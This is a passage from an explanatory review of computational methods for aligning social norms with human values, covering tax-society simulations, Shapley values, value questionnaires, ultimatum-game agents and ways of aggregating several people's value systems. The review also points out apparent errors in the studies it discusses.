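An equality score of 0.95 corresponds to a Gini index of only 0.025, and a fairness score of 0.93 means that about 97 per cent of evaders finish in the poorest group. Montes and Sierra call these norm sets optimal, but the search stops once a set scores above 0.9, so better ones may exist and the exact rates are partly accidental.

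The equality norms tax all groups at similar rates and return similar amounts to each. The fairness norms tax the two richest groups heavily, because evaders who escape detection end up there, and send much of the money to the middle. They take almost nothing from the poorest group and give it almost nothing, so evaders who fall into it stay there.

That group has 40 members and the society has only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the group have always paid their taxes. The norms keep them poor along with the evaders. Montes and Sierra report that many other honest agents also end up in the lower half of the wealth range. Few people would call this tax system fair, but the fairness measure depends only on where the evaders end up.

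### What does each norm contribute?

A fine has no effect if the authority never catches anyone, so its contribution depends on the other norms in force. Montes and Sierra handle this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. (It has nothing to do with moral values.) For each combination K of the other norms, they calculate how much alignment rises when norm i joins, and then take a weighted average:

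φ(i) = Σ [k! (m − k − 1)! / m!] × [Algn(K ∪ {i}) − Algn(K)]

Here k is the number of norms in K and m is the number in the full set. With four norms, norm i can join eight combinations of the other three. The weight is 1/4 when it joins none of them, 1/4 when it joins all three, and 1/12 in each of the other six cases. Weighting the improvements this way gives the same result as adding the norms one at a time in every possible order and averaging the improvement that norm i makes.

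Montes and Sierra remove a norm by setting its numbers to baseline values that leave the society as it started: no tax, equal shares of the fund, no detection and no surcharge.

| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Surcharge | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Each column should add up to the improvement over the start. The equality and fairness columns do (for equality, 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61). The last column adds up to 0.83 instead of 0.88, so one of the printed figures may be wrong.

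Paying tax money back narrows the distribution of wealth more than collecting it does, so Montes and Sierra are mistaken when they conclude from the equality column that collection narrows it and repayment matters little. Taxing everyone at the same rate leaves the Gini index unchanged, and these rates are not far apart. If we take the average member of each group and ignore evasion, the first round of taxes lowers the index only from 0.32 to 0.31, and paying the fund back lowers it to 0.21. Redistribution has a low Shapley value because "removing" it means paying every group the same share, which would have lowered the index to 0.22 anyway. A Shapley value measures a norm against the chosen baseline, and redistribution's would be much higher against a baseline in which the state kept the money.

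The zero for tax rates in the last column also needs care, because a norm can raise alignment in some combinations, lower it in others, and still average out at zero. Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm sometimes lowers alignment in the sets tuned for fairness and for both values.

### Can one norm set serve several values?

Two values are compatible to degree d under a norm set if the set's alignment with each of them is at least d. The highest such d is the lower of the two alignment scores. Montes and Sierra compared the three norm sets in this way and then ran the search again to maximize the lower score.

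| Norm set | Equality | Fairness | Compatibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Tuned for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Tuned for both by multiplying | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Tuned for compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Pursuing fairness serves equality reasonably well, but the reverse is not true. Montes and Sierra describe the two values as very incompatible under the equality norms. That seems too strong, because fairness started at −0.59. The equality norms raise the share of evaders in the poorest group from about 20 to 36 per cent, though far less than the other sets of norms do.

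Compatibility in this sense is a property of a set of norms. Schwartz's circle predicts which values tend to conflict in general. This measure is more useful to someone drafting rules because it shows whether those particular rules can serve two values at once.

None of these searches uses a ranking of the two values, but a decision maker can apply one afterwards by weighting the scores. Among the four sets in the table, the equality norms score highest only if equality weighs almost five times as much as fairness. The fairness norms score highest if fairness weighs more than about 2.2 times as much as equality. For nearly every ratio in between, the set tuned by multiplying scores highest. Serramia and colleagues' quantitative method gives two ranked values weights of 2 and 1, and with those weights that set scores highest whichever value comes first. Reversing the ranking therefore does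 not always change which norms are chosen, even when the values decide the choice, because the same compromise can score highest under both rankings.

Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, avoid combining the values into one score. They use the same tax society, but different groups hold different values:

- The government wants equality.
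- The middle group wants fairness.
- The richest group wants the largest possible share of total wealth.
- The second-richest group wants to gain as much as possible from the common fund.
- The poorest group wants a low tax rate for itself.
- The second-poorest group has no value of its own, so that the researchers can see how other people's values affect it.

Three of the five are just the interests of a group, so the search models bargaining as much as moral choice.

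Their program, NOVA, treats each value as a separate objective and uses four evolutionary algorithms to search for norm sets that no other set dominates. One set dominates another if it is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. Usually more than one set passes this test. For instance, none of the four sets in the table above dominates another, so all four would pass.

In NOVA, the agents make the final choice by voting. Each agent puts a high weight, such as 0.8, on the norm setting it cares about most, divides the rest among the other settings, and votes for the set with the highest weighted total. Agents therefore vote on their preferences about the norms themselves, such as a particular group's tax rate, and the values don't directly affect the vote. The search also doesn't use a society's ranking of values, because Riad and colleagues assume that all the values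 have equal priority.

### Definitions that a program can check

The Gini index is a widely used measure of equality, but many values have no standard measure. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, which they revised in 2026, set out a way to construct one. They represent a value as a tree of concepts. An abstract value such as fairness is at the top, more specific concepts are below it, and each branch should end in a property that a program can check. (Strictly, it is a directed acyclic graph, because a concept can have two parents. Equal treatment, for example, comes under both equality and social justice.)

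For the mutual-aid app, fairness divides into balanced give and take and a balanced division of labour. Balanced give and take can be defined by either of two properties. One compares a member's requests for help with her offers to help, and the other compares them with the number of times she was chosen to help. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that at first counts only the times a member was chosen. Some members volunteer but are never chosen, so the app stops them from asking for help. The community then adds the property that counts offers. The outcome reveals a fault in the definition of fairness, and the community corrects it without changing the abstract value.

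Each concept also has an importance from −1 to 1, and a parent's importance is the average of its children's. The alignment of a community's behaviour is

Σ (importance of property × degree to which the behaviour satisfies it) / number of properties

In their example, the norms spread tasks evenly among volunteers, which satisfies the division-of-labour property to degree 0.9. Incentives to volunteer satisfy the give-and-take property only to degree 0.5. The two properties have importances of 0.5 and 1, respectively, so the score is (0.45 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.475. This score understates how well the norms do, because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance, so even perfect behaviour would score only 0.75.

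It is easy to make mistakes when writing the properties. The give-and-take property should mean that members do not ask for more help than they offer, but the printed formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1. The error is easy to correct, but an optimiser using the formula as printed would reward the greedy members whom the community wanted to discourage.

Osman and d'Inverno are trying the approach with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, who work with four values: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They plan to give feedback on how well individual decisions and medical protocols fit those values. Doctors who have to approve a checkable definition of autonomy will probably notice mistakes that a designer working alone would miss.

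### Judging outcomes or judging actions

Evasion is the hardest test for the tax society. In the sample run that Montes and Sierra show, most of the evaders end up as the richest agents. The equality norms still reach 0.95 because ten rich evaders among 200 agents barely affect the Gini index. A real tax authority would worry that honest taxpayers might notice and start evading too.

The simulated taxpayers can't change their behaviour in response to the tax rate or the surcharge. They pay even when the rate is 79 per cent, and evaders keep evading however large the surcharge is. Penalties therefore take money from evaders but never deter anyone, so the surcharge's Shapley value of 0.01 is weak evidence of how fines would affect equality in a real society.

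The incentives may even favour evasion. Montes and Sierra do not make clear whether the surcharge is a percentage of the unpaid tax or of the evader's wealth. If it is a percentage of the tax, an evader under the equality norms pays on average 0.44 × 1.61, or about 71 per cent, of what an honest person with the same wealth pays. No setting in the search range would then make evasion cost more than honesty, since the two cost the same on average even at the maximum of a one-half chance of being caught and a 100 per cent surcharge. Montes and Sierra left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how agents decide.

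Serramia and colleagues instead judge actions directly. The decision maker supplies two numbers for each action and value, without having to predict what anyone will do. But the resulting score does not depend on compliance, so a duty to clean up litter scores the same whether everyone obeys it or nobody does. Montes and Sierra object that such methods take a norm's support for a value as given, when they should derive it from evidence about outcomes.

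Their own method needs more information and different skills. The designer has to supply:

- the features that describe a state;
- the norms, with the numbers left blank;
- a model of how agents behave;
- a measure of each value;
- a rule for combining the measures.

The simulation can show how norms interact, which adding up separate scores can't do, and it can find tax rates that nobody would have thought to list. But the search covers only norms that the designer wrote, so it could never produce a new one, such as publishing the names of tax evaders. Montes and Sierra also warn that even a fairly small number of norms can make the search too large.

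Simulation is the better method for norms that consist largely of numbers, such as tax rates and speed limits, provided that the designer varies the agents' behaviour and the measures of value to see whether the selected norms change. A direct judgement is easier to defend when people object to an action in itself. For example, even if lying improved most outcomes in a simulation, someone who values honesty would not take this as a reason to permit lying.

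The two approaches can work together. Osman and d'Inverno allow a property to apply to an action as well as an outcome, such as the property that lying is never acceptable. The designer of the tax society could add a property of this kind that forbids giving honest members of the poorest group less than an equal share of the fund. That would rule out the fairness norms in the table, which give the poorest fifth of the population only 2 per cent.

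## How are people's values measured, and do they predict which norms people follow?

Most of the methods described so far need someone to say how much each value matters. A border authority can declare that safety comes first, but if it wants to act on the public's values, it has to find out what they are. It may also want to know whether people who rank safety highly are more likely to follow rules that promote safety. Psychologists have studied both questions, mostly with questionnaires.

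### Asking people what matters to them

In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 specific values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for a value they oppose to 7 for one of supreme importance. One item, social justice, counts towards universalism. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) explains that this survey is too long for the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples in many countries, and that people with little education find it difficult.

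Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person without abstract words, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. One item for self-direction describes someone who thinks it is important to have new ideas and be creative, and who likes to do things in his own original way. The European Social Survey uses 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values. Two portraits measure a value only roughly. The errors largely cancel out in a national average, but they can easily change how one person's values rank.

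Many formal methods need a ranking of values. Milton Rokeach's older survey gets one directly by asking people to rank the values in two lists of 18. Schwartz objects that the lists leave out tradition and power and are too abstract for many respondents.

He also warns against inferring values from opinions about policy. In Ronald Inglehart's measure of materialism, people choose among goals for their country, such as fighting rising prices. When researchers replaced that goal with creating more jobs, the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially. People may also choose free speech as a national goal because they are tolerant, or because they belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. For the same reason, support for passport checks is poor evidence that a person values safety.

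### What a centred score can supply

People use rating scales differently, and some rate almost everything as very important. Researchers therefore centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating over all the items from their score for each value. Suppose Ana rates security 6 and stimulation 4, and her ratings average 5. Ben rates them 4 and 2, and his ratings average 3. After centring, both score +1 for security and −1 for stimulation. The correction assumes that Ana uses higher numbers than Ben for the same level of importance. If she does care more about everything, centring removes a real difference between them.

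Centring also fits Schwartz's account of how values guide action. In his example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether people go depends on how they weigh the two groups against each other, so the relative importance of their values matters more than how highly they rate values overall.

Sorting a person's scores gives the ranking that some formal methods need, and centring the scores doesn't change their order. But the ranking may be fragile. If security scores 0.05 higher than self-direction, the qualitative method of Serramia and colleagues gives security absolute priority, although the person might score them in the opposite order next week. It would be safer to treat values with similar scores as equal, or to check whether swapping them changes the selected norms.

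Centred scores are a worse source of weights. About half of them are negative, and a negative weight would raise a norm's score for demoting a value that the person only considers less important than average. Adding a constant makes the scores positive, but the constant can then determine which norm is chosen. Suppose a survey gives civility a centred score of 0.5 and timeliness −0.5, and the decision maker uses these scores in the litter example.

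| Constant added | Weight of civility | Weight of timeliness | Ratio | Selected norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 | Oblige agents to clean all litter |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Oblige agents to clean litter in their way |
| 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 | None |

The same answers lead to three different results because the questionnaire doesn't measure how much of one value a person would give up for another. A decision maker who needs to know that has to ask about trade-offs directly. She also has to work out which norms promote which values, since the questionnaire covers only the values.

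### Do people act on the values they report?

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) ran three studies of whether values relate to common, recurrent behaviour, and found that the strength of the link varies greatly between values.

| Link with the behaviour that expresses the value | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
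| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Later studies broadly support the claim that values and behaviour are connected. In *Value Tradeoffs Propel And Inhibit Behavior*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017) had 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States report their values and rate both their own behaviour and a partner's. Their statistical analysis distinguished the 19 refined values and 19 corresponding kinds of behaviour. In *Behavioral signatures of values in everyday behavior in retrospective and real-time self-reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues asked 703 people to recall their behaviour and, in a second study, had participants report what they were doing at the time. Both studies found meaningful associations between values and behaviour.

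Self-reports probably exaggerate the connection between values and behavior, because someone who wants to seem kind may overstate both how much she values benevolence and how often she helps people. Ratings by other people and observed choices are better evidence. *Self presentation and values*, a University of Helsinki research group's summary of its own work, reports that people's values predict how altruistic their peers say they are and what they decide in economic games.

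People's values are consistently related to their actions, but the connection is usually weak. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, cite a study by Andrew Miles that used European Social Survey data and found that values predicted 15 actions in every country he examined. They also cite a review of environmental psychology by Robert Gifford, who found the correlation consistent but so weak that predicting an action requires other variables too.

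Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure explains much of why some values predict behaviour better than others. Most people are expected to help their friends, so those who rank benevolence low may help almost as often as those who rank it high. Few norms require anyone to seek adventure, so people are freer to act on how much they value stimulation. Tradition fits this explanation less obviously, because customs are themselves norms. But many customs bind only members of a particular religion or community, so behaviour still varies widely across a population.

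The Helsinki group's work gives this explanation some support, since the link between values and behaviour depended on conformity to social norms. A simpler reason for weak correlations, according to *Mental representations of values and behaviors*, is that a single behaviour often expresses several values. People disagreed especially about behaviour thought to express self-enhancement. Working late, for instance, might reflect ambition in one person and worry about losing her job in another. Social pressure and this ambiguity could both weaken correlations, and a low correlation doesn't show which matters more.

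If Bardi and Schwartz are right, values predict behaviour least where norms are strongest, which is usually where someone choosing norms will want predictions. Knowing how highly a public ranks security would then be of little help in predicting which travellers will show their passports.

A value can be a reason people follow a norm even if the two are only weakly correlated, because studies of differences between individuals can't detect a reason that everybody shares. Suppose everyone in a village values benevolence and helps their neighbours for that reason. A study of the village would find no correlation between the value and the behaviour, because neither varies.

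### Values and norms in the ultimatum game

Mercuur and colleagues built agents that act on values or norms and compared them with people playing the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer demands part of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the split, both get nothing. A purely self-interested responder in a single game would accept any positive offer, but people sometimes reject offers as high as 40 per cent.

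The human data contain 5,950 demands and replies from five earlier studies. A typical experiment had 16 proposers and 16 responders, who stayed anonymous and changed partners each round. Mercuur and colleagues scaled the sum at stake to 1,000.

Their value-based agents care about wealth and fairness. The number D says how much more an agent values wealth than fairness, so wealth has a weight of 1 + D/2 and fairness 1 − D/2. An agent that gets a share x of the money satisfies wealth to degree x. It satisfies fairness to degree f = 1 − |0.5 − x|/0.5, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one player takes everything. The utility of the share is

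u(x) = −(1 + D/2) / (x + 0.5) − (1 − D/2) / (f + 0.5)

The constant 0.5 in the denominators comes from a follow-up paper in 2020. The proposer demands the share with the highest utility. By this formula, an agent with D = 0 demands about 525 and one with D = 1 about 743, while any agent with D below about −0.12 demands exactly half. A responder accepts if her share has a higher utility than rejection, which she treats as completely fair but worth no money. A responder with D = 0 accepts any share above about 17 per cent of the sum.

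The norm-based agents do what they think their opponents expect. A responder averages the demands she has seen and rejects anything higher. A proposer demands the average of the lowest demand he has seen rejected and the highest he has seen accepted. For example, if responders have rejected 700 and accepted 550, he demands 625. Agents with no experience act at random.

A third kind of agent learns to make money. It chooses among eleven portions of the sum, and after each round it adds its winnings to the score of the portion it chose. The higher a portion's score, the more likely the agent is to choose it. The table compares people's first-round behaviour with the settled behaviour of each kind of agent.

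| | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Offers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Value-based agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Norm-based agents, random start | 494 | 178 | 50% |
| Money-making learners | 551 | 259 | 60% |

The value-based agents look by far the most human, but this is less impressive than it seems because Mercuur and colleagues fitted two parameters, the mean and spread of D, to just two figures, people's average demand and acceptance rate. The spread of demands is a more independent check, and the agents' demands vary less than people's. By the formula above, about 65 per cent of the fitted agents would demand exactly half.

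The other models also had adjustable settings and still failed. Changing the norm-based agents' starting behaviour could produce realistic demands, but the acceptance rate always settled at about 50 or 100 per cent. The learners made realistic demands only when other agents rejected many of their demands.

Over ten rounds, people's demands rise slightly, while their acceptance rate dips and then recovers. The value-based agents can't reproduce this because they never change. Norm-based agents that start from human first-round behaviour match the demands in almost every round, but their acceptance rate falls at once to about half. Mercuur and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of agent, without letting any agent switch between values and norms. When about 10 of the 32 agents were norm-based, most of the averages fell within the 95 per cent confidence intervals for human play, but no mixture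 captured the recovery in acceptance after the fifth round.

Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values keep behaviour stable while norms let it change. This reasonably describes their model, in which values are fixed by design, but the model is weaker evidence about people because nobody measured the players' values. The researchers suggest checking the fitted numbers against survey data and interviewing players about their reasons.

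The model also has trouble separating the influence of values from that of norms. Many people arrive at the game already believing that one should split money evenly. That belief is a norm, but the model only counts expectations that players form during the game. As a result, someone who demands half because of the existing norm will look like someone who values fairness.

### Recovering one person's weights from play

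In the 2019 model, each agent follows either values or norms. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, combined the two in a single agent:

demand = w × value demand + (1 − w) × norm demand

The weight w ranges from 0 for someone who follows only norms to 1 for someone who follows only her own values. If w is 0.5, an agent with a value demand of 743 and a norm demand of 625 asks for 684. Responders combine two acceptance thresholds in the same way.

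After calibration, the simulated players demanded 558 on average in the first round, close to the human 562. By the tenth round they demanded 647, compared with 584 for people, so their demands had risen about four times as much as people's. The paper reports an average w of −0.6, but w is a weight between 0 and 1, so the labels of the two settings were probably swapped. If so, the average weight is 0.5 and the average D is −0.6, close to the −0.55 of the earlier model.

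An observer cannot work out an agent's value demand D and weight w from a single demand. An agent that asks for 684 when the norm demand is 625 might have w = 0.5 and a value demand of 743, or it might be greedier but more deferential to the norm, with w = 1/3 and a value demand of 802. If the norm demand rises to 649, the first agent will ask for 696 and the second for 700, so the observer can tell them apart only by seeing how they react when the norm changes.

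Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested this on simulated players by searching 19,392 combinations of D and w for the best match. With four rounds or fewer, an average of 69 combinations led to the same demand. After ten rounds, the search found a single best combination in 57 per cent of cases, and more rounds helped little.

| Method after ten rounds | Cases with a single best answer | Extra interactions |
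| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation only | 57.4% | None |
| Play further rounds as the responder | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| Ask what the player would demand if an earlier reply had been different | 83.5% | 1.8 |

Hypothetical questions are efficient because the observer can choose the ones that change the norm demand most. A real person might struggle to answer them because she would have to imagine a different fourth round and remember everything else she had seen by then.

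These results are a best case because the observer knows the exact formula the players use, and the players apply it without mistakes or changes of mind. Even then, the observer cannot tell from demands how strongly an agent prefers fairness once its value demand is exactly half. The researchers also judged accuracy by how well the estimates reproduced demands, not by how close the estimates were to the true D and w. The results don't show that the method would recover a real person's weights.

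### Values for a particular decision

Wealth and fairness are relevant values in a game about money, but a person's general ranking of values may not apply to every decision. Someone might rank freedom above safety in most matters but safety above freedom during a pandemic. In *What Values should an Agent Align with*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues therefore developed Axies, a method for finding the values that matter in a particular context.

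The method starts from a collection of people's opinions:

1. A program shows each annotator one opinion at a time, choosing those least similar to the opinions and values already covered.
2. The annotator names any values behind the opinion and adds keywords.
3. The annotators meet to merge their lists, starting with the most similar pair of values.
4. They write down the goal that defines each remaining value.

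Six researchers and graduate students, in two groups of three, applied Axies to 59,461 Dutch opinions about relaxing Covid-19 restrictions and 3,221 about energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The resulting lists of values included mental health, economic security and autonomy for Covid-19, and landscape preservation and energy independence for energy policy. Two graduate students with a background in policy then rated how useful it would be to know citizens' preferences about each value. Another 72 people, recruited online, judged how clear the values were and used them to label opinions.

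The policy raters found the values from each context much more useful for decisions in that context than Schwartz's ten. The online participants also applied the Axies values to opinions more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about where they applied, although agreement was low for all the lists. Schwartz's values were clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the Covid-19 ones. The two groups' lists for the same context differed, but each value on one list overlapped with at least one on the other.

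This is a good reason to use specific values when consulting the public about a specific policy. A resident can more easily say whether she prefers an open landscape or energy independence than whether she prefers security or self-direction. But each new policy area needs its own list, and some items on the list may not be values. The energy lists include inevitability and distrust, which are opinions about the situation more than standards for judging it. Liscio and colleagues also didn't test whether specific values predict behaviour better than general ones.

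### Choices and the reasons people give

Once there is a list of values, researchers still have to find out how each person ranks them. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues did this in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* for the energy consultation, in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policy options and could explain their choices. The researchers considered five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They treated a value as relevant to an option if annotators had found it in at least 20 participants' reasons for choosing that option.

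The simplest method estimates a person's values from her choices alone. It scores each value by adding up the points she gave to the options that value is relevant to. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so it scores 100 for everyone and always ranks first or ties for first. A resident therefore has no way to show through her choices that she cares little about cost.

Siebert and colleagues also used people's stated reasons, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If one value ranks above another based on a person's choices, but the person's reason for an option mentions only the lower one, the program stops counting the higher value towards that option. It makes a similar correction when a person's reasons for two options conflict, and uses the reasons to break any remaining ties.

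Suppose a resident gives 60 points to letting the municipality take the lead and 40 to generating energy at a few large sites. She explains the first choice by saying that somebody has to take charge, which counts as leadership, but doesn't explain the second.

| Value | Score from choices | Score after considering her reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
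| Cooperation | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60, and wins the tie |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

Leadership rises to first place, as it should. Self-determination, meaning that residents make their own decisions about energy, comes second, even though she never mentioned it and wants the municipality to decide. The program corrects only values that ranked above leadership, so self-determination keeps its 60 points.

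To test the methods, two evaluators read people's choices and written reasons and judged which of two values each person preferred. On the comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgment 3.31 times as often as the method that used only choices. But the evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, or 45 per cent. And because they had read the written reasons, a method that ignored those reasons was bound to look worse.

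Nobody asked the participants whether the estimated rankings were right. Siebert and colleagues suggest doing so in future, which would help with honest mistakes. It would help less if a resident opposes wind turbines because they would lower the price of her house but writes about the beauty of the landscape. She would make the same choice for either reason, and the method would rank nature and landscape highly based on a reason that didn't motivate her.

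### Habit, learned rules and sanctions

Bicchieri's account of norms explains compliance without ranking values. In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) use reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn which actions bring rewards, to compare explanations of compliance. A driver in Britain might keep left because she values safety, but also from habit, because she has learned what others expect, or because she predicts a penalty.

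The ultimatum game gives mixed evidence about these explanations. The money-making learners did not match people's behavior in the first round, which counts against the idea that people split money fairly only because they have learned to from being rejected. But these learners reproduced some of the later ups and downs that the agents with values and norms missed. The norm-based agents tracked changes in people's demands without using values. Both results depend on very simple models of learning, so more realistic learners might do better.

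Situations in which the possible motives lead to different behaviour would be more informative than another correlation. Suppose a government bans visits to nursing homes during an epidemic, and the disease then disappears while the ban and the fines remain. People who obeyed to protect the residents should start visiting again, while those who feared a fine should stay away. If the government then stopped enforcing the ban, the second group should start visiting too. Anyone who still stayed away might be acting from habit or doing what the neighbours expect, and seeing how they respond when the neighbours' behaviour changes would help distinguish the two.

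These motives can also act at different times. Parents who value safety may teach a child to keep left before she can weigh safety against progress. As an adult she keeps left out of habit, so her own ranking of values predicts almost nothing about which side she drives on. It may still predict how she would vote on a proposal to change the rule.

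## How can norms be selected for people who rank values differently?

A population survey will find many different rankings of values, but a legislature can usually enact only one law on each matter. The simplest way to combine these rankings into one law is to sort people into groups, average each group's answers, and weight the groups by size. Serramia and colleagues tried this with real survey data in 2023.

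### Three countries and two laws

The data came from the 2017 round of the European Values Study, a large survey that is separate from the European Social Survey. The researchers imagined policy makers in Sweden, the Czech Republic and Albania who had to permit or prohibit two things: adoption by same-sex couples, and divorce when it is justified. The relevant values were religion and permissiveness. The method had three steps:

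1. Divide the respondents by whether they said religion was important in their lives. Assume that those who said yes rank religion above permissiveness and that the others rank permissiveness first. The larger group sets the country's ranking, and each group's share of respondents becomes the weight of its value.
2. Use each group's answers to two other questions as its value's judgement of the two actions. One question asked whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, and the other whether divorce can be justified. Rescale the answers to run from −1 to 1.
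3. Score each norm by multiplying weights by degrees of promotion and adding up, then select the best sound set.

| | Sweden | Czech Republic | Albania |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Adoption, judged by religion | 0.44 | −0.09 | −0.64 |
| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.58 |
| Divorce, judged by religion | 0.56 | 0.01 | −0.33 |
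| Divorce, judged by permissiveness | 0.76 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.62 |
| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.29 |

The Swedish score for permitting adoption is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. In each product, the first number is the value's weight and the second is how far the norm promotes that value. The degree of promotion equals the judgement of the action because the researchers assume that skipping an action is exactly as bad as doing it is good, and count a permission as fully as an obligation. A prohibition's score is the negative of the matching permission's score. The program therefore permits both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibits both in Albania.

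Sweden and the Czech Republic rank the two values in the same order but interpret religion differently. Religious Swedes judge adoption by same-sex couples favourably (0.44), while religious Czechs are slightly against it (−0.09). Religious Swedes are also more favourable than non-religious Albanians, who are against it (−0.58). Serramia and colleagues conclude that to select norms, the decision maker needs to know how a society understands each value as well as how it ranks them.

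The ranking also makes little difference to these results. If Albania had Sweden's weights, permitting adoption would still score −0.60, because both Albanian groups judge it negatively. A different ranking could reverse only the result for adoption in the Czech Republic, and only if religion weighed more than 1.3 times as much as permissiveness.

The values matter so little because the program's weighted sum is roughly the average answer of the whole country. Each weight is a group's share of the respondents, and each judgement is that group's average answer. The program permits adoption if the overall average is on the favourable side of the scale, so a policy maker could get the same recommendation without considering values.

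The averages and the majority ranking also discard a lot of information. A country where 51 per cent of people put permissiveness first gets the same ranking as one where 99 per cent do. Using shares as weights keeps that difference in the scores, but the program loses it when it turns a score into a law. The Czech score of 0.07 corresponds to an average answer of about 2.9 on a five-point scale whose midpoint is 3, yet the program permits adoption just as it does in Sweden. The averages also don't show whether people agree, so non-religious Albanians' judgement of divorce, −0.18, could come from a group that is mildly doubtful or from one that is deeply divided.

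The survey questions are also not about the law. Someone may think that divorce is rarely justified and still want it to be legal. The candidate norm makes this problem worse. It applies only when a divorce is justified, so the recommended Albanian law would forbid only the divorces that people have good reason to seek. Serramia and colleagues present the case to illustrate their method, and it is not evidence of which laws Swedes, Czechs or Albanians want. Whether a majority's values could justify such a prohibition is a separate moral question.

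### Finding a compromise value system

Instead of letting the larger group set the ranking, a decision maker can look for the value system that is closest to everyone's. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed a method for this, and Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, extended it. This is called aggregation, and it requires a definition of distance. For rankings of values, they start from

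Uₚ = (Σ wᵢ × |Rᵢ(j) − R(j)|ᵖ)^(1/p), summed over every person i and every value j.

Rᵢ(j) is the position person i gives value j, R(j) is its position in the compromise, and wᵢ is person i's influence. The program looks for the compromise R that minimises Uₚ. The same kind of formula works for numerical judgements.

As the parameter p rises from its minimum of 1, large disagreements count for more. When p is 1, the program minimises the total disagreement, which favours the majority. When p is infinite, it minimises only the largest disagreement. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first solution utilitarian and the second egalitarian, and they link the egalitarian one to Rawls's concern for the worst-off.

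Suppose three people have to agree on how to weigh safety against free movement at the border. They give safety weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the rest goes to free movement. If all three have equal influence, the formula gives these compromises:

| p | Compromise weight of safety | Total distance from the three | Largest distance | Value ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Free movement |
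| 2 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.43 | Free movement |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.38 | Safety |
| Infinite | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.35 | Safety |

When p is 1, the compromise is the median, so the third person could raise her figure from 0.9 to 1 without changing the result. When p is 2, it is the ordinary average, and when p is infinite, it is halfway between the two extremes. The ranking reverses between p = 2 and p = 3. A method that follows the ranking would then switch from an open border to passport checks, even though nobody has changed their mind and two of the three people still prefer free movement.

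The choice of p is therefore a moral choice, and it can determine which norms a society gets. Serramia and colleagues had already chosen p = 2, without saying so, when they averaged the answers about adoption and divorce, because that value of p gives the average as the compromise.

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied their method to the Dutch energy consultation and to the European Values Study. They report that different values of p led to different compromises, and that the results differed between the two datasets. They also measured what the majority gives up when the compromise moves towards a minority. In the border example, raising p from 1 to infinity increases the total distance by 0.25 and reduces the largest distance by the same amount.

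A decision maker who can't settle on one p might want a compromise that does reasonably well for several. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) presents a method for this and reports that earlier attempts leaned heavily towards p = 1. One likely reason is that the total distance among a thousand people can run into the hundreds, while the largest distance stays below 1, so a program that adds the two will mostly minimise the total. The new method changes the weights to balance the principles.

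High values of p, though called egalitarian, have two drawbacks. First, people have a reason to exaggerate. If the third person at the border claims a weight of 1 instead of 0.9, the compromise for infinite p moves from 0.55 to 0.60, closer to what she really wants. Second, the influence weights wᵢ drop out of the formula when p is infinite, so if the method is combining the value systems of countries, a very small country with unusual values affects the result as much as a very large one.

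### Choosing how to aggregate

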